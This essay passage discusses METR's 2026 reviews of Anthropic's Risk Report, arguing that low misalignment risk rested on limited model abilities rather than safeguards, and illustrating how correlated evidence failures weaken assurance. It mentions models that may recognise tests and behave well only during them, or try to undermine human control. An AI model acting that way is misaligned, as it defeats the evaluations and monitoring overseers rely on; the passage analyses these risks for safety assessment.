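In their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that the risk from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

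These judgements are consistent. Someone can believe that a bridge will hold because only cyclists use it, and also that the engineers inspected it badly. That person should insist on a better inspection before anyone drives a lorry across.

Better evidence would matter to Anthropic's own argument. If a model had severe hidden misalignment that affected its behaviour everywhere, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm. It therefore relies heavily on the claim that such misalignment is "very unlikely". It bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. Suppose each of these would miss a badly misaligned model half the time. If they fail independently, all four will miss it about 6% of the time, but if they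 always fail together, all four will miss it 50% of the time. One possible shared cause of failure is that models recognise tests and behave well during them, which Anthropic admits may be more common than it believes. Cotra adds that there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that training may only have taught models to do well on the tests.

Jurkovic and colleagues had limited evidence too. Their review was fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Some examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed. A reader who had only the public report might therefore have deferred to Anthropic too readily.

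METR had far more access to non-public data when it reviewed Anthropic's claims about AI automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

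If Ruth defers to METR, she should believe that the models of July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophe, but she shouldn't assume this will stay true for long. The main reason not to worry about misalignment was that those models had limited abilities, and Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for the next few months. Ruth can accept all of this and keep her 90% forecast, which covers the rest of the century.
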